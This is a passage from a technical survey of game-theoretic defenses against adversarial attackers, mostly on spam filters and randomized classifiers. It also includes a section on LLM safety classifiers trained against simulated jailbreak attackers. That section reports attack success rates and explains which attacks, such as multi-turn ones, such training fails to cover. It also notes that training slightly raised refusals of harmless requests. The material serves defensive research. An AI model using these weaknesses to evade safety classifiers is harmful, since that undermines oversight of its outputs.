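The Nash filter scores higher if the sender responds as the model predicts and lower if the sender does nothing. On the provider's mail, the gain is 0.013 and the loss is 0.033, so a defender who wants the highest average score should use the filter there only if the predicted response is at least 72% likely. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%.

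In another test, they trained the filters on old mail and ran them on later mail from real senders. The Nash version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. For the support vector machine, another standard classifier, the counts were 65 and 2. As with the Stackelberg tests, these results don't show that spammers respond as the model predicts.

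In the tests, Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_A$, the sender's penalty for changing a message, from the newest mail available at training time. Varying $\rho_A$ barely affected accuracy on that mail, although it did affect accuracy on later mail, so they settled on a single value for all four collections.

### When a defender should use the Nash filter

According to Brückner and colleagues, playing the equilibrium is rational only if both sides move at the same time, know both cost functions and all available choices, try to minimise their own costs, and face a game with one equilibrium. The other side's costs are hard to know, as the difficulty of estimating $\rho_A$ shows. An attacker may also accept a loss in order to hurt the provider, and the 2009 paper points out that the Nash filter can then have a higher cost than one designed for the worst case.

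Probing undermines the assumption of simultaneous moves. An attacker who sends test messages and watches which ones pass learns about $w$ before choosing $x'$. In the small example with both penalties at 1, the equilibrium is $w = 3$ and $x' = 3$. Learning that $w$ is 3 doesn't help the attacker, because 3 was already the best response to it. What changes is the defender's best choice. If the attacker will see the filter, the defender can count on the response $x' = 6 - w$, and the cost becomes

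$$\theta_D = -w(6-w) + \frac{w^2}{2},$$

which is lowest at $w = 2$. The defender's cost is then −6, compared with −4.5 at the Nash weight. The attacker's cost falls too, from 13.5 to 10, because a weaker filter calls for smaller changes. So the Nash filter doesn't collapse when an attacker probes it, but it stops being the best filter to install.

How much this matters depends on the case. In the email tests described in the previous section, the Stackelberg filter and one for simultaneous play won about equally often. The loss is also this limited only if the defender models the attacker's costs and options correctly. An attacker who probes the filter responds to its actual behavior, including any weakness the model left out.

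### Safety classifiers trained against a simulated attacker

For spam, a defender can write a rough formula for how much a spammer loses by changing a message. No comparable formula exists for requests to a language model, so some researchers use a second language model to write the attacks instead.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, used this approach to train DuoGuard, a small safety classifier for English, French, German and Spanish. The attacker is a generator, a language model without safety restrictions. Training starts from about two million labelled examples and repeats four steps:

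1. For each example, the generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language. Harmful examples should stay harmful, and harmless ones harmless.
2. The classifier labels the new versions, and those that it gets wrong join its training data.
3. The classifier trains from scratch on the enlarged data.
4. The generator trains to favour versions that the classifier got wrong over versions that it got right.

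In the theory behind this loop, the generator's reward is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ of the new message $\tilde x$. If that probability is 0.9, the reward is 0.11. If it is 0.1, the reward is 2.3. The whole game is

$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

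The last term penalises the generator for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the distribution of messages the original model would write. It serves the same purpose as the sender's penalty in the spam model.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium. They also state that, for a suitable $\beta$, alternating best responses converge to it, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor in each round. The proof assumes that both players can choose any probabilities over a finite set of texts, except that the classifier must give every label at least some positive minimum probability. Real neural networks are more constrained, and the practical loop differs from the one in the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained pair reached an equilibrium. For example, the practical loop keeps old mistakes in the training data, which probably helps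 against cycling because the classifier continues to train on earlier attacks while it learns new ones.

On six English benchmarks, DuoGuard had an average F-measure (F1 score) of 74.9 out of 100. LlamaGuard3, a classifier from Meta with 16 times as many parameters, scored 63.4. The two classifiers were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the game. A fairer baseline is the same classifier trained only on the starting examples. The first round of the game raised its scores substantially in French, German and Spanish. However, English made up 81% of the starting examples and only 13% of the new ones, so part of the gain may come from having more text in the other languages. All six benchmarks are also fixed collections, so they don't measure how well the classifier performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

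Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train the language model itself to refuse, rather than a separate classifier. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate safety classifier then judges the request and the reply:

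| Event | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is harmful | loses | gains |
| Reply is not harmful | gains | loses |
| Defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | gains | loses |
| Defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | loses | gains |

Half of the starting requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker earns a further reward if the rewritten request stays as harmful or harmless as the original. After each batch, the model updates on its experience in both roles, and the updated model plays both roles in the next batch.

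The attacker and defender seem to improve each other when trained together. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. When they trained both, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, gave nearly perfect results on that kind of attack but weaker results on outside benchmarks.

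The table shows attack success rates before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of attacks. PAIR is an automated search that keeps revising a single request, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 30% → 15% | 88% → 62% |
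| 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 31% → 19% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 22% → 11% | 76% → 66% |

The training that produced this improvement also raised the largest model's refusal rate on harmless requests written to look suspicious, from 0.8% to 3.1%. On another test of harmless requests, the model complied slightly more often after training.

### Attacks that the simulated attacker cannot produce

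Liu and colleagues also present a theorem stating that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the judge will score the defender's reply to every prompt as safe. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. But even at an exact equilibrium, the guarantee is weaker than it seems because of the theorem's assumptions about the attacker.

The proof starts from the defender's option to refuse, which by assumption earns a reward of 0. Because the defender can always refuse, its average reward at equilibrium can't be below 0. If some prompt gave the defender less than this average, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so at equilibrium every prompt earns the defender at least the average. Every prompt therefore earns at least 0, which counts as safe.

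This works only if the attacker can switch to any prompt. If the simulated attacker can write only prompts from some set $P$, the defender's replies to prompts outside $P$ affect neither side's reward. The pair can therefore be in equilibrium while the defender answers every harmful request outside $P$.

Deng and colleagues' formulas show how narrow that set can be in practice. Against a given classifier, the generator's best response is

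$$p_\phi(\tilde x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)\; p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)^{-1/\beta}.$$

The generator draws on the same messages as the original model but writes those that the classifier handles badly more often. A message that the original model would never write still has a probability of zero, and rare messages stay rare. If $\beta$ is 1 and the classifier never gives the correct label a probability below 0.01, no message can become more than 100 times as frequent as it was under the original model. An attack that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts then appears at most once in ten billion. With two million examples and eight versions of each, a round has about 16 million attempts, which will almost certainly not include it.

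A smaller $\beta$ gives the generator more freedom. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the limit from 100 to 10,000. But the generator also reacts more sharply to every change in the classifier, which makes cycling more likely, as weak penalties did in the one-feature example. Liu and colleagues likewise penalise their model for moving away from a reference model. In both methods, the penalty steadies the training but also keeps the simulated attacker close to what an existing model would write.

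The X-Teaming results are consistent with this limit. In training, the attacker sends one request and the defender gives one reply, so the defender never trains against attacks that build up over a conversation. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training halved PAIR's success rate but cut X-Teaming's by only about an eighth. The smallest model, however, improved more against X-Teaming than against AutoDAN, another automated search that uses single requests. After training, X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time against each of the three models.

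## Why an equilibrium filter is random

The Nash filters of the previous section give the same message the same verdict every time, which can be stable because each side can settle on a compromise. A filter that must either flag a message or pass it cannot compromise in this way. In the two-phrasing game, the only equilibrium was a random choice. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) studied a defender who can use any rule. They found that the defender should usually still randomise, and worked out which rules to mix and how often.

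### The two payoffs

The defender receives a message from a sender who is an attacker with probability $p$ and harmless otherwise. A harmless sender picks message $v$ with a known probability $P_N(v)$ and pays no attention to the filter. An attacker picks $v$ to maximise

$$U_A(v,c) = R(v) - c_d\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ flags } v].$$

Here $R(v)$ is the attacker's reward from the message, $c_d$ is the detection cost, and the last factor is 1 if filter $c$ flags $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker keeps the reward even when the filter flags the message. The defender's payoff is

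$$U_D(v,c) = -U_A(v,c) - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\sum_{v'} P_N(v')\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ flags } v'].$$

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and loses another $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm. The false-alarm term includes the factor $(1-p)/p$, which is the number of harmless senders per attacker. The attacker cannot affect this term, so both sides have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game, which makes the equilibria much easier to compute.

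An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), explains why a fixed threshold is usually unstable. An attacker who knows the threshold attacks just below it. The defender's best response is to lower the threshold just enough to catch that attack, and the attacker then drops below the new threshold. This cycle stops only if the penalty for detection is so small that the attacker prefers to attack at full strength and get caught.

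### What each side does at equilibrium

A random filter affects the attacker's and the defender's payoffs only through $\pi(v)$, the probability that it flags message $v$. Suppose it flagged a more rewarding message less often than a less rewarding one. No attacker would send the less rewarding message, so every flag on it would be a false alarm, and the defender would stop flagging it. So at equilibrium, the flagging probability never falls as the reward rises.

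The attacker's payoffs determine the size of the increase. An attacker who mixes between two messages must expect the same payoff, $R(v) - c_d\,\pi(v)$, from both. If one message is worth 1 more than the other and the detection cost is 4, the filter must flag the more valuable message 25 percentage points more often.

The defender can produce any such pattern by choosing at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward. A threshold of $t$ flags every message worth at least $t$ to the attacker. Each threshold gets a probability equal to the increase in $\pi$ at that point, and any probability left over goes to flagging nothing. With 20 possible messages, the defender therefore needs to consider only 21 thresholds instead of over a million ways to decide which messages to flag.

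These thresholds apply to a message's value to the attacker, whereas an ordinary filter applies its threshold to a spam score. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that standard methods such as logistic regression fix the shape of the decision boundary in advance, so they can't be optimal here unless the attacker's reward function has the same shape.

The attacker's probabilities follow from the defender's indifference. Let $\alpha_v$ be the share of attacks that use message $v$, and compare two filters that differ only in whether they flag $v$. Flagging it gains the defender $c_d\,\alpha_v$ from caught attacks and costs $\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,P_N(v)$ in false alarms. If the filter flags $v$ sometimes but not always, the two must be equal:

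$$c_d\,\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,P_N(v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v).$$

So the attacker copies the harmless senders, but only among the most rewarding messages. If harmless senders send one of these messages twice as often as another, so does the attacker, and neither message is more suspicious than the other. The attacker's probabilities must add up to 1, so the attacker starts with the most rewarding message and works down until the total reaches 1. The least rewarding message in use typically gets whatever probability remains.

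### A three-message example

Suppose there are three possible messages, one sender in six is an attacker, the false-alarm cost is 2, and the detection cost is 4. There are then five harmless senders per attacker, so the multiplier in the formula is $5 \times 2/4 = 2.5$.

| Message | Reward | Share of harmless messages | Chance of a flag | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/4 |
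| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The formula gives message 3 a share of $2.5 \times 0.1 = 1/4$ and message 2 a share of $2.5 \times 0.2 = 1/2$. Message 1 gets the remaining quarter. The filter flags nothing half the time, only message 3 a quarter of the time, and messages 2 and 3 the other quarter.

The attacker has no reason to change, because all three messages earn 1 on average: $1 - 0$, $2 - 4 \times 1/4$ and $3 - 4 \times 1/2$. To check the defender's side, take 600 senders, 100 of them attackers:

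| Message | Attacks | Harmless messages | Gain from flagging all | Cost of flagging all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 350 | 100 | 700 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Flagging messages 2 and 3 neither helps nor hurts the defender, and flagging message 1 would be a mistake.

The defender's payoff is −2 per attacker. No fixed filter does as well once the attacker knows what it flags. If the filter flags nothing, the attacker sends message 3 and the defender's payoff is −3. If it flags only message 3, the attacker sends message 2, and false alarms bring the defender's payoff down to −3 again. All other fixed filters do worse.

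With the random filter, the defender's payoff is −2 whichever message the attacker sends. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium mix always gives the defender the best guaranteed payoff, which is a reason to use it even if attackers aren't rational. But another filter can do better against a predictable attacker. If a crude script always sends message 3, a filter that always flags that message gives the defender a payoff of 0, while the equilibrium mix still gives −2. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender could first look for attackers who follow a consistent pattern and use the random filter on the rest.

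The filter flags message 3 only half of the time, even though harmless people rarely send it, because the flagging probabilities depend on the attacker's rewards and detection cost. If harmless people sent message 3 even less often, say 1% of the time, with 29% of the time for message 2, the flagging probabilities would stay the same, but the attacker would use message 3 in only 2.5% of attacks.

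The attacker's payoff rises in steps as the defender's false-alarm cost increases. In the example, the payoff is 1 for any false-alarm cost between 0.8 and about 2.7. At a cost of 4, the attacker drops message 1 and the payoff rises to 2. The filter then flags only message 3, and does so a quarter of the time. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same stepwise pattern in their numerical tests. An attacker may therefore need only a rough estimate of the defender's false-alarm cost to choose well.

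They also calculated a larger case, in which a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, and harmless users average 20 accesses. Under their formulas, about 97% of attackers make between 23 and 30 accesses, only slightly more than the average harmless user. The filter flags nothing 36% of the time and flags a user with 30 accesses only 6% of the time. An attacker who made 100 accesses would gain just as much on average, but if many did so, the defender would flag everyone at that level.

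### What the model leaves out

Dritsoula and colleagues' model fits cases where detection comes late. A malicious app may earn money for weeks before the store removes it, and a false news story can spread before a platform labels it. They say the model doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks mail before delivery, because the spammer gets nothing from a flagged message. A safety classifier that stops an answer before the user sees it is closer to the spam filter.

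If a flag in the three-message example also takes away the attacker's reward and prevents the defender's corresponding loss, the filter flags message 2 with probability 1/6 and message 3 with probability 2/7. It is still random and still stricter on more rewarding messages. But the attacker no longer copies the harmless senders exactly. The harmless senders send message 2 twice as often as message 3, while the attacker sends it 2.3 times as often.

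The model also assumes that every attack has the same detection cost, that there is only one type of attacker, and that each side chooses once. It treats the payoffs, the odds of facing an attacker and the frequency of each harmless message as common knowledge. A defender who misjudges the detection cost will choose the wrong flagging probabilities.

In one of their experiments, a defender who had classified users only by their accesses to a valuable server also began to use the share of each user's connection attempts that failed. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the new feature. When both sides knew about it and had adjusted, most of that benefit disappeared, although the defender still did better than with one feature.

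Other models have led to similar conclusions. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý (2014) studied a detector with an ordinary score and a choice of thresholds. Choosing the threshold at random forced a rational attacker into less efficient attacks and substantially reduced the defender's expected loss. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, also arrived at a filter with a random threshold.

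### Mixing two existing filters

A defender often has a few trained filters and can either use the best one or switch between them. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) found that the better choice depends on whether the attacker is targeting a particular message or attacking indiscriminately.

Suppose the defender uses filter 1 with probability $q$ and filter 2 otherwise, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds a message that gets past one of them. If the defender happens to use the other filter, the message still passes with probability $1-\Delta$. The attacker's chances are therefore:

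- after evading filter 1: $q + (1-q)(1-\Delta) = 1 - (1-q)\Delta$
- after evading filter 2: $(1-q) + q(1-\Delta) = 1 - q\Delta$

The attacker will evade whichever filter the defender uses more often, so the defender should use each filter half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability $1 - \Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the fraction of messages on which the filters disagree. If $\Delta$ is 20%, the attack succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 94% for a 70/30 mix and 100% for a single filter.

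This answer doesn't depend on how accurate the filters are, so less accurate filters can do better against targeted attacks. Two filters that each make errors on 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so a targeted attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Two filters with 20% errors can disagree on up to 40%, which could reduce the attacker's success rate to 80%. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that looking only at targeted attacks is too narrow, not as a reason to use bad filters.

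With indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use only the more accurate filter. Suppose filter 1 has an error rate of 10%, filter 2 has one of 5%, and the attack turns 30% of correct verdicts into errors whichever filter the attacker goes after. Using only filter 2 gives an error rate of 33.5%, and an even mix gives 35.25%. Mixing can still be worthwhile if the less accurate filter is much harder to attack and using it half the time leads the attacker to go after it. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to the indiscriminate case, and spear phishing, which uses emails written for a particular victim, closer to the targeted one.

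Another experiment, using email from the company Enron, tested how well an attacker could copy a random filter. The filter switched at random between two filters trained on separate sets of features. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the advantage faded with more training data because the two filters became more alike. Switching also doesn't stop an attacker who can find one message that gets past both filters.

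### The dispute over random classifiers

Researchers in image recognition have a similar dispute about attackers who change a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, modelled this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker also incurs a small penalty for changing pictures. They proved that no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack can form an equilibrium. If the attacker pushes pictures just across the boundary between two labels, the defender does better by relabelling the strip where they land, and the old attack is then no longer the best one.

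They also proved that, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixture combines that classifier with the best response to the attack on it, so an attack on one usually fails against the other. In their toy example, an attacker can get 8 pictures mislabelled. Moving the classifier's boundary reduces this to 7, and an even mixture reduces the average to 6.5.

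Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained the main network, which was chosen 80% of the time, on attacked pictures, and the other on attacks against the main one. Under attack, the mixture labelled 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked pictures.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) overturned that advantage with an attack called ARC, which it tested on mixtures built by the same method. One mixture appeared to label 61.1% of pictures correctly under a standard attack, but only 40.7% under ARC, about 5 points below the single network. The experiments therefore no longer support the method, though Pinot and colleagues' theorem can still be true, because it assumes exact best responses and trained networks only approximate them.

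In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) studied when such mixtures are useful. They proved that a random mixture's error rate under attack is never higher than that of its worst member. Averaging the members' scores, a common alternative, has no such guarantee, and they constructed a case in which the average does worse than either member. But the guarantee is weak, because a defender could use the best member alone.

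Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, tried to explain the conflicting findings. They describe when a mixture beats every classifier it draws on, and when a deterministic classifier from a larger set does at least as well as the mixture. The two-phrasing game shows how both can be true. An even mix of blocking A and blocking B stops, on average, half of the attacks and half of the harmless messages. Tossing a coin between blocking both phrasings and blocking neither gives the same result. The mix wins only because the game doesn't let the defender block both or neither. If it did, one of those fixed rules would be at least as good as the mix.

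That argument doesn't apply to the three-message example, where the defender can choose any possible fixed rule but still does better by randomising. The messages differ in value, and the attacker weighs a higher reward against a greater risk of detection. Each fixed rule would lead the attacker to a different message, so tossing a coin between those rules and telling the attacker the result would work less well than keeping the result hidden.

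### Attackers who try again

All these models give the attacker one attempt. If a fixed filter flags a message, sending it again achieves nothing. If a filter makes a new random choice each time and flags the message with probability 1/2, the chance of getting through at least once in five tries is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%.$$

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that for this kind of reason a randomised defence can be less secure than its deterministic counterpart. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible when the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. It also argues that randomness makes defences harder to test. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten tests in a row, so testers could easily conclude that the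 filter stops it.

One reply is that retrying may carry a penalty. At a flagging rate of 50%, an attacker gets one flag per success on average, so retrying is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more from a success than they lose from a flag. At a rate of 90%, the average is nine flags per success. A provider can impose this penalty by banning accounts, but a ban achieves little if a new account is free.

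The filter could also compute its random choice from the message and a secret key, rather than choosing afresh each time, so that identical copies always get the same verdict. An attacker could still get a new random choice by changing a word, so the choice may have to depend on something harder to change, such as the account.

Suppose the filter in the three-message example blocks messages before delivery and the attacker faces no penalty for being flagged. If the filter makes a new draw for each attempt, the attacker sends message 3 until it passes and earns 3. If it makes only one draw per attacker, message 3 passes half of the time. Otherwise the attacker has to fall back on message 2 or message 1, each with an overall probability of 1/4, and the average reward drops to 2.25. In the two-phrasing game, however, a fixed draw helps the attacker, who can send A and then, if the filter blocks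 it, B, and is certain to get through within two tries. With independent draws, two tries succeed only 75% of the time.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making several random draws in advance and always using their majority verdict. With enough draws, the resulting deterministic classifier's worst-case error is closely related to that of the random one. The method suits a classifier that is usually right and makes occasional random errors, but it would not preserve the equilibrium filter in the three-message example, which flags message 2 only a quarter of the time. A majority of many draws would almost always let that message through, so the attacker could send it without risk.

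## What common knowledge assumes, and models that do without it

The equilibrium filter in the three-message example depends on the defender's estimate of the attacker's detection cost. The filter flags message 2 a quarter of the time and message 3 half of the time because the defender believes that a flag lowers the attacker's payoff by 4. Suppose new accounts are easier to get than the defender thinks, and a flag lowers the payoff by only 2. The three messages then give the attacker average payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2, so the attacker always sends message 3.

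The equilibrium models in the previous sections cannot represent such a mistake because they assume common knowledge of the game. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in security, where each side tries to hide information from the other.

### Three separate assumptions

Common knowledge of a game combines three assumptions: the attacker knows the filter or can work out how the defender will choose it, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, and each side knows that the other will choose a best response. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend greatly on which one fails.

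In the three-message example, the equilibrium filter guarantees the defender −2 per attacker whichever message arrives, even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter or picks a message at random.

A mistake about payoffs is different because the guarantee of −2 was calculated from them. The table shows the results when the defender installs the filter designed for a detection cost of 4 but the true cost is different. As in Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the defender gains whatever the attacker loses when flagged.

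| True detection cost | Attacker's payoff from messages 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker sends | Defender's payoff | Payoff with the right filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 | message 3 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | a mix | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | 1, 0, −1 | message 1 | −2 | −1.5 |

If the true cost is 2, the right filter flags message 3 half the time and never flags message 2. The attacker earns 2 against either filter, so the defender's extra loss comes entirely from false alarms on message 2, which no attacker sends. If the true cost is 8, the right filter flags half as often as the installed one, and the extra loss again comes entirely from false alarms.

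### A prior over types of attacker

The standard way to model unknown payoffs is a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a type, which determines their payoffs and which only they know. Everyone shares a prior, a set of probabilities for the types. If only the attacker's type $\tau$ is unknown and its prior probability is $\pi(\tau)$, an equilibrium is a filter $d^*$ and a plan $a^*(\tau)$ for each type such that

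$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\psi_D(d^*,a^*(\tau),\tau) \;\geq\; \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\psi_D(d,a^*(\tau),\tau) \quad \text{for every } d,$$

$$\psi_A(d^*,a^*(\tau),\tau) \;\geq\; \psi_A(d^*,a,\tau) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every } \tau.$$

The defender does best on average over the types, and each type of attacker does best for itself.

Suppose 40% of attackers in the three-message example have a detection cost of 2, because they buy accounts in bulk, and 60% have a cost of 4. The equilibrium filter is still the original one. The bulk buyers always send message 3. The others send message 2 ten times out of twelve and each of the other two messages once. The defender's payoff is −2.4 per attacker. The same filter remains optimal until bulk buyers make up half the attackers. Above that share, the defender should stop flagging message 2.

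Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this approach to regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a yes or no. The learner has partial knowledge of the adversary's objective, which it expresses as a prior. The paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, and compares the resulting model with a Nash model (the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on one type of adversary), a worst-case model and ordinary linear regression. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, studied the same class of games, in which the two sides' goals conflict without being exact opposites.

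Harsanyi's approach still requires common knowledge of the prior, though not of the payoffs. Both sides must agree that 40% of attackers are bulk buyers, and know that they agree. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this just as unrealistic in security. The requirement matters less in some games. In Roussillon and Loiseau's Bayesian model of filtering, which has much the same structure as the three-message example, the defender's equilibrium strategy is always the one with the best guaranteed payoff. The defender can therefore calculate it without knowing what attackers believe about the prior, although the defender's own prior must still be right.

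### Forecasting the attack instead of solving the game

Adversarial risk analysis drops the shared prior. It is a method in which the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals and beliefs instead of assuming them known, and then treats the attack as an uncertain event, like the weather. For a defender who moves first, the best choice maximises

$$\sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a \mid d), \qquad p_D(a \mid d) = \Pr\big[a = \arg\max_{x} \Psi_A(d,x)\big].$$

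Here $p_D(a \mid d)$ is the defender's probability for attack $a$ if the defender chooses $d$. The capital $\Psi_A$ is the attacker's expected payoff, which is random to the defender. Rios Insua and colleagues note that the solution need not be a Nash equilibrium, since the two methods start from different information. The method supports only the defender's decision, so the attacker doesn't have to agree with the analysis.

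Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, used the method to build a spam filter. Their starting point was Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter, which assumes that the defender knows exactly which spam messages the attacker would turn into the message received. Naveiro and colleagues weight each possible original $x$ by the probability $p(x \to x')$ that the attacker would turn it into $x'$. The filter flags $x'$ if

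$$\sum_x p(x \to x')\,P(x \mid \text{spam}) \;>\; \frac{L_h}{G_s}\cdot\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{spam})}\cdot P(x' \mid \text{harmless}),$$

where $L_h$ is what the defender loses by flagging a harmless message instead of passing it, and $G_s$ is what the defender gains by flagging a spam message instead of passing it.

In the earlier example, a message makes up 1 in a million spam messages and 10 in a million harmless ones, and the attacker might also produce it by disguising another 200 in a million spam messages. Suppose spam and harmless mail are equally common, and a correct verdict scores 1, a miss −1 and a false alarm −10. Then $L_h$ is 11 and $G_s$ is 2, so the right-hand side is 55 in a million. The left-hand side is $1 + 200p$ in a million, where $p$ is the probability that the attacker uses this disguise. The filter should flag the message if $p$ is above 27%. Dalvi and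 colleagues' defender, who is certain of the attacker's plans, would set $p$ to either 0 or 1.

To estimate $p$, the defender has to look at the problem from the attacker's side. An attacker with a spam message picks the change $a$ that maximises

$$r_a\,u_A(\text{flagged},a) + (1-r_a)\,u_A(\text{passed},a),$$

where $r_a$ is the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the altered message gets flagged and $u_A$ is the value of the result, including the cost of the change. The defender knows neither $r_a$ nor $u_A$, so the calculation runs as a simulation:

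1. Draw a possible set of values $u_A$ and estimates $r_a$ from the defender's probability distributions for them.
2. Find the best change for an attacker with those values and estimates.
3. Repeat $K$ times, and estimate $p(x \to x')$ as the share of draws in which the best change turns $x$ into $x'$.
4. Put the estimates into the flagging rule.

In Naveiro and colleagues' experiment, a spammer gains 5 if the message passes, loses 5 if the filter flags it, and loses another 0.5 for adding a word. The spammer also likes to gamble, so the value of a net gain $g$ is $e^{0.5g}$. If the spammer thinks the unaltered message has a 90% chance of being flagged, adding a word is worthwhile if it lowers that estimate below about 87%. A defender who doesn't know the spammer's estimate for the altered message can draw possible values at random. If 700 of 1,000 draws fall below the break-even point, the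 defender would put the probability that the spammer adds the word at 0.7.

### A test on spam

Naveiro and colleagues used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Each email is represented by which of 54 words it contains. They trained on three quarters of the emails and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message and knew the true probability that each version would be flagged.

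The defender's distributions for the spammer's gain and loss had means of 5 and standard deviations of only 0.1. The cost of adding a word ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. The defender was less sure of the spammer's estimate $r_a$, and the experiment varied how much less. With a small amount of uncertainty about it, and with all errors counting equally, the results were:

| Filter | Spam | Accuracy | Missed spam | False alarms |
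|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | unaltered | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | altered | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | altered | 91.9% | 18% | 2% |

(The published table puts the ordinary filter's false-alarm rate at 68%, which doesn't fit the accuracy in the same row. It is probably a misprint for 6.8%.)

The new filter did better on altered spam than the ordinary one did on unaltered spam. This is partly because, like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, it is lenient with suspicious messages that nobody has disguised. The simulated spammer almost always added a word, so the test hardly penalised this weakness. In principle, the new method can handle undisguised spam better than Dalvi and colleagues' filter, because a defender who expects some careless spammers can give such spam a higher probability.

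The advantage held when the spammer could add two words. It also held on two other collections, including Ling-Spam, the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used.

| Collection | Missed spam: ordinary | Missed spam: new | False alarms: ordinary | False alarms: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60% | 19% | 7% | 4% |
| Enron-Spam | 100% | 31% | 28% | 13% |
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

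The main practical drawback is computing time. To classify one message, the filter has to run a separate simulation for every original that could have led to it. If a spammer could add or remove any of 54 words, there would be about 18 quadrillion possible originals. If a spammer can only add one word, a message that contains ten of the words has eleven possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues also tried using a random sample of the possible originals. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5% when they used half of them, and to 84.1% when they used a tenth, with the filter then missing 37% of the spam.

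### Beliefs about beliefs

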